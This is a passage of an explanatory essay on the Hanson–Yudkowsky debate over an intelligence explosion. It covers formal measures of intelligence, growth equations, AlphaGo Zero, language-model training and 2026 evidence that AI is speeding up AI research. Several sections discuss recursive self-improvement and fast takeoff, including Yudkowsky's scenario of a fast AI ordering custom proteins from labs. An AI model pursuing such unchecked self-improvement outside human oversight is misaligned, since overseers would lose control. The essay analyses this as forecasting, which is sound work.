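where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The symbols mean the following:

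- *π* is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from what it has seen so far.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment *μ*.
- *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, which serves as a measure of its complexity.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.
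- *Υ(π)*, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score for intelligence.

An agent scores well if it can succeed in many different environments, especially simple ones, without knowing in advance which one it is in. This is an answer to the complaint that nobody can say what general intelligence is. But the score is a weighted sum of separate performances, so it can rise because one change helps everywhere or because someone has improved a thousand unrelated skills, and the score doesn't show which happened. It also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment.

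Hutter had already described an agent, which he called AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. This is a short, general theory of ideal intelligence, and nobody has anything like it for betterness. But AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so practical progress consists of finding good approximations. These might be one clever shortcut or thousands of specialized ones.

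Another paper by Legg, which a commenter linked in the same thread, gives Hanson some support. Legg proved that a program which can learn to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be about that complex. So no short program that a computer can run will learn to predict every sequence. But an AI could outdo people by predicting more of the sequences that matter than they do, even if it couldn't predict them all.

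*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to find solutions that rank high by some standard, in many fields, without using too much computation. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky put little weight on definitions, though, and wrote that a definition is part of a theory and can't settle what will happen. Early scientists could ask why fire is hot by pointing at the bright stuff coming out of the sticks, long before anyone could define fire correctly.

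### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky preferred to ask what an AI would gain by spending its mental work on becoming smarter. He explained this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it produces fewer. Fermi's team reached an average of 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out with a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

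Yudkowsky used the reactor only to illustrate how a small change in one quantity can turn a process that dies out into one that runs away. He described three possibilities for AI. If each improvement requires exponentially more work than the last, self-improvement fizzles. If AIs are just more workers in a large economy, growth speeds up gradually, which he took to be roughly Hanson's view. If an AI can quickly turn its gains into better algorithms and more hardware, there is an intelligence explosion.

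A simple equation, again only an illustration, shows how sensitive the outcome is. Let *I* be the level of intelligence and suppose that

*dI/dt = kI^p*,

where *k* sets the initial speed and *p* describes the returns. When *p* is below 1, doubling intelligence less than doubles the speed of improvement, and when *p* is above 1, it more than doubles it. With *k* = 0.1 a year and a starting level of 1, the results are:

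| *p* | Level after 5 years | Level after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 2.00 | Infinite |

No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so for *p* = 2 the equation must stop being accurate before the tenth year. The middle column is more useful because it shows that halfway to the explosion, the three cases still look fairly similar, and someone with rough measurements might struggle to tell them apart.

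To estimate the returns, Yudkowsky reused his 2008 argument from human evolution. He added that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This comparison assumes that the two steps were about equally large, which brings back the problem of measuring intelligence with a single number. The equation has the same problem, because if intelligence is really a hundred skills, each may have its own returns, and the skills that stall will limit the total.

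The statistician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing for most of the book but wasn't sure that he had fully answered Hanson's example of Engelbart's tools. If the thinking that an AI could take over is 90% of research, infinitely fast thinking would make research ten times faster. That is far more than any word processor could achieve, but the remaining tenth of the work would still take as long as before. Häggström suggested that a smarter AI might find ways to speed up that part as well, and then asked why the same argument wouldn't apply to word processors. One answer is that an AI might be able to redesign a laboratory, which a word processor can't do, but the feedback loop alone doesn't establish that an AI could.

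Someone at Jane Street had made a practical version of this objection, that building a factory takes a long time however fast a machine thinks. Yudkowsky replied that humans had built their factories far faster than evolution built the machinery of cells, and that an AI might outpace us in the same way. For example, it could email a DNA sequence to a laboratory and get custom proteins back in 72 hours. For a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, that wait would be equivalent to about 8,000 years, so its progress would depend largely on how much it could work out without running an experiment.

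## What have later arguments and AI systems shown?

The 2013 book of the debate includes the summary in which Hanson linked to *The Betterness Explosion*, but it does not reprint the piece itself. In March 2023, the political writer Richard Hanania called his podcast interview with Hanson "Waiting for the Betterness Explosion", which is listed in *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*.

In the meantime, Hanson had restated his doubts without the joke in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a world run by brain emulations. Muehlhauser (2016) reprints the relevant passage from the book in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In it, Hanson compares a local takeoff to the plot of a supervillain comic, then lists fifteen objections to it in one paragraph.

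Many of Hanson's later arguments are familiar from 2011, but his explanation of why scores on mental tests correlate is more specific. He cites research suggesting that many distinct parts of the brain contribute to each task. Suppose the brain has 100 modules that vary independently, and each test adds up the contributions of 60 modules picked at random. Two tests will then share about 36 modules, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 36/60 = 0.6, even though there is no general factor. An engineer who improved one module would raise scores on about 60% of tests, but only slightly on each.

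The passage is so dense that it looks stronger than it is. Romeo Stevens, a commenter, complained that Hanson's sources support his claims much less firmly than he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. Several objections are about lone inventors, such as the objection that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress. They apply less to a large company that runs thousands of copies of an AI.

Another commenter, J. Storrs Hall, thought Hanson was probably right about foom but described a feedback loop that needs no self-improving machine. Once a technology visibly works, it attracts money and talent that speed up its development, as happened to aviation after the Wright brothers showed their airplane in Paris. In 2016, Hall thought this was beginning to happen in AI.

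### AlphaGo Zero and the first scorecard

In 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. Yudkowsky thought this counted heavily against Hanson, because the program did better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up. He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But human players had the same rules and board, and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

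Hanson answered that this was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. He seems right that one game can't settle a dispute about minds in general. Still, Yudkowsky's comparison shows that a machine needs little accumulated human knowledge wherever it can easily generate its own practice.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong review, uses the whole book of the debate to compare how surprised each man's readers would have been by what happened afterward. The reviewer kept to this one document to avoid picking out especially good or bad predictions.

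| Question | Who did better, according to the reviewer | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was Cyc, the hand-entered store of knowledge, a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | Modern systems do far more and have no use for it. |
| Would AI arrive before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI is well on its way and emulations look as distant as in 2008, but both men were very unsure of the timing. |
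| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson | Most developers now use one basic design and reuse parts of trained networks. |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Hanson | A better version of that design would help with speech, images and text alike. |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Progress from 2012 depended on enormous growth in computing. |
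| Does human content matter much? | Too unclear to call | AlphaGo Zero did without it, while language models depend on it. |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. His clearest win was on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Nobody has disproved this, but it would have been a poor guide to the next decade, when researchers got most of their results by running fairly old methods on far more hardware.

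The reviewer's verdict in Hanson's favor on sharing is less certain. One commenter was surprised by it, because there is no good way to transfer knowledge between two language models except by training one on the other's output, and developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. But locality depends on whether rivals can catch up, which they can do by copying published methods even if knowledge is never transferred directly between models.

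Yudkowsky has since claimed that systems like GPT-3, an early large language model, vindicate him because Hanson would have expected each skill to need separate training. The reviewer searched the book for the argument Yudkowsky remembered making and couldn't find it. But Yudkowsky had suggested something close to it at Jane Street, where he said there might be a "master trick" for acquiring content.

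### One method, many skills

Large language models are the best test so far of whether anyone can raise many mental skills at once. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. They score it by its average loss,

*L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)*,

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. The quantity *e^L*, called perplexity, is easier to picture: a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

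To predict the next line of a court ruling, a recipe or a proof, a language model has to learn something about law, cookery and algebra. The same training rule adjusts the same network for all of them, so developers don't write a separate program for each. Developers later add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and teaches it, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. But the model already has much of its breadth before then. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that the loss from the prediction stage can be used to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of that stage.

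Next-token prediction counts against Hanson's parody, because he had asked for signs of something general that would improve a wide range of mental capacities, and it does that. It also supports the commenter who said in 2011 that engineers could make progress by experiment without a grand theory, since no one can fully explain why the method works so well.

But Hanson was right about much outside the method itself. The models get their breadth from what people have written, so their success depends on content as much as on architecture. They also need so much hardware that they come from large companies that sell their output to the world, rather than from a small team in a basement. Another commenter on the 2023 review divided the credit similarly, saying Yudkowsky was right about very general architectures and short timelines, and Hanson about the importance of computing power, investment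 and big commercial projects.

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the loss is an average, so it doesn't show whether intelligence is one thing.

A test that Google researchers published in November 2026 shows how uneven the resulting skills can be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to about 86%. Questions about visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text questions.

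This is a good example for someone who thinks of intelligence as a bundle of skills. The same paper mentions AI's recent successes in advanced mathematics, and it would be strange for a single general ability to handle that but fail at counting mugs. Yet the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrong, so it doesn't measure how common such failures are. We should also expect much of the drop from occasional errors. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. And a person with weak eyesight can still be a good scientist. An intelligence explosion depends on whether AI research is among the skills that improve.

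### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI now seems to be speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. It reviewed data on training, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

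These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

A faster pace also doesn't prove recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration of 90% in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. One new method and a lot of investment, as in Hall's story about aviation, may be enough to nearly double the speed of progress. The case for self-improvement therefore depends more on METR's attribution than on the doubling.

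If the attribution is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes roughly like this:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training it) multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and growth in compute stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
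2. Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, which takes both labour *L* and compute for experiments *K*. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to *√(LK)*. With *K* unchanged, a rate two to three times as high requires four to nine times the labour.
3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

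Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity, but even a sixfold speed-up would far exceed anything Engelbart got from his tools. Yudkowsky had said that the UberTool story would end differently if the tool could take over the thinking, and AI seems to be starting to do that. But in Cotra's model, doubling the rate of progress takes ten times the labour. Hanson had warned that simple equations for self-improvement leave out this kind of diminishing return.

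More of the acceleration may come from compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that counting this compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. In his model, progress is proportional to *L^0.55 × K^0.45*, where *L* is labour and *K* is compute. Ten times the labour alone makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. If he is right, the self-improvement loop depends on chips that other firms make, which is closer to Hanson's picture of a whole economy speeding up. But AI would still be an indirect cause of the extra speed, since the company would have less reason to buy the chips without it.

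Google DeepMind's experience is harder to interpret. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The first statement should count for more because it rests on measurements, while the second is an executive's remark in an interview, but the situation may have changed between the two.

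The evidence shows that the self-improvement loop exists and is strong enough to matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Whether the loop leads to an explosion depends on whether the acceleration continues. Cotra notes that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling in speed fits a process that levels off at a higher speed about as well as one that keeps accelerating.

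### Ideas or hardware?

The sources of progress matter because an AI can think of a better algorithm in an afternoon, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. The 2023 review sided with Hanson on this point, but Kaplan now writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he says outside estimates have typically been too high.

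This partly supports Yudkowsky, who had expected better algorithms to matter most. It doesn't make the basement scenario plausible again, because Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The company needs it to find out which ideas work. "Algorithmic progress" can also include a thousand small changes to data and training that together make a model ten times as efficient, as well as deep insights into the architecture of minds. Hanson expected the field to advance through such small changes.

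### Has any project pulled ahead?

Rivals have stayed close so far. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted how many days models that anyone can download took to match the earlier scores of the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had put the usual gap at about four months and noted that it resets with every round of releases. Hanson had guessed that the leader in brain emulation would not be much more than a year ahead, and the lead in AI looks shorter than that.

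This is good evidence against a local takeoff up to now. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a constant lag in days can turn into a growing lag in ability. Mozilla measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in terms of how long they take a person. The length that the best closed models can manage has been doubling every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so the leaders can handle tasks about

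*2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74*

times as long. If the doubling time fell by half and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be *2^(4.4/2.75)*, or about 3. With a doubling time of two weeks, it would be several hundred.

Raschka's count also leaves out models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz observes that, based on public models alone, someone can still argue that Anthropic's pace hasn't changed apart from one jump. He says the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. Competitors and people who rely on public benchmarks could therefore underestimate how far ahead a company is if it uses its best model for research and delays releasing it.
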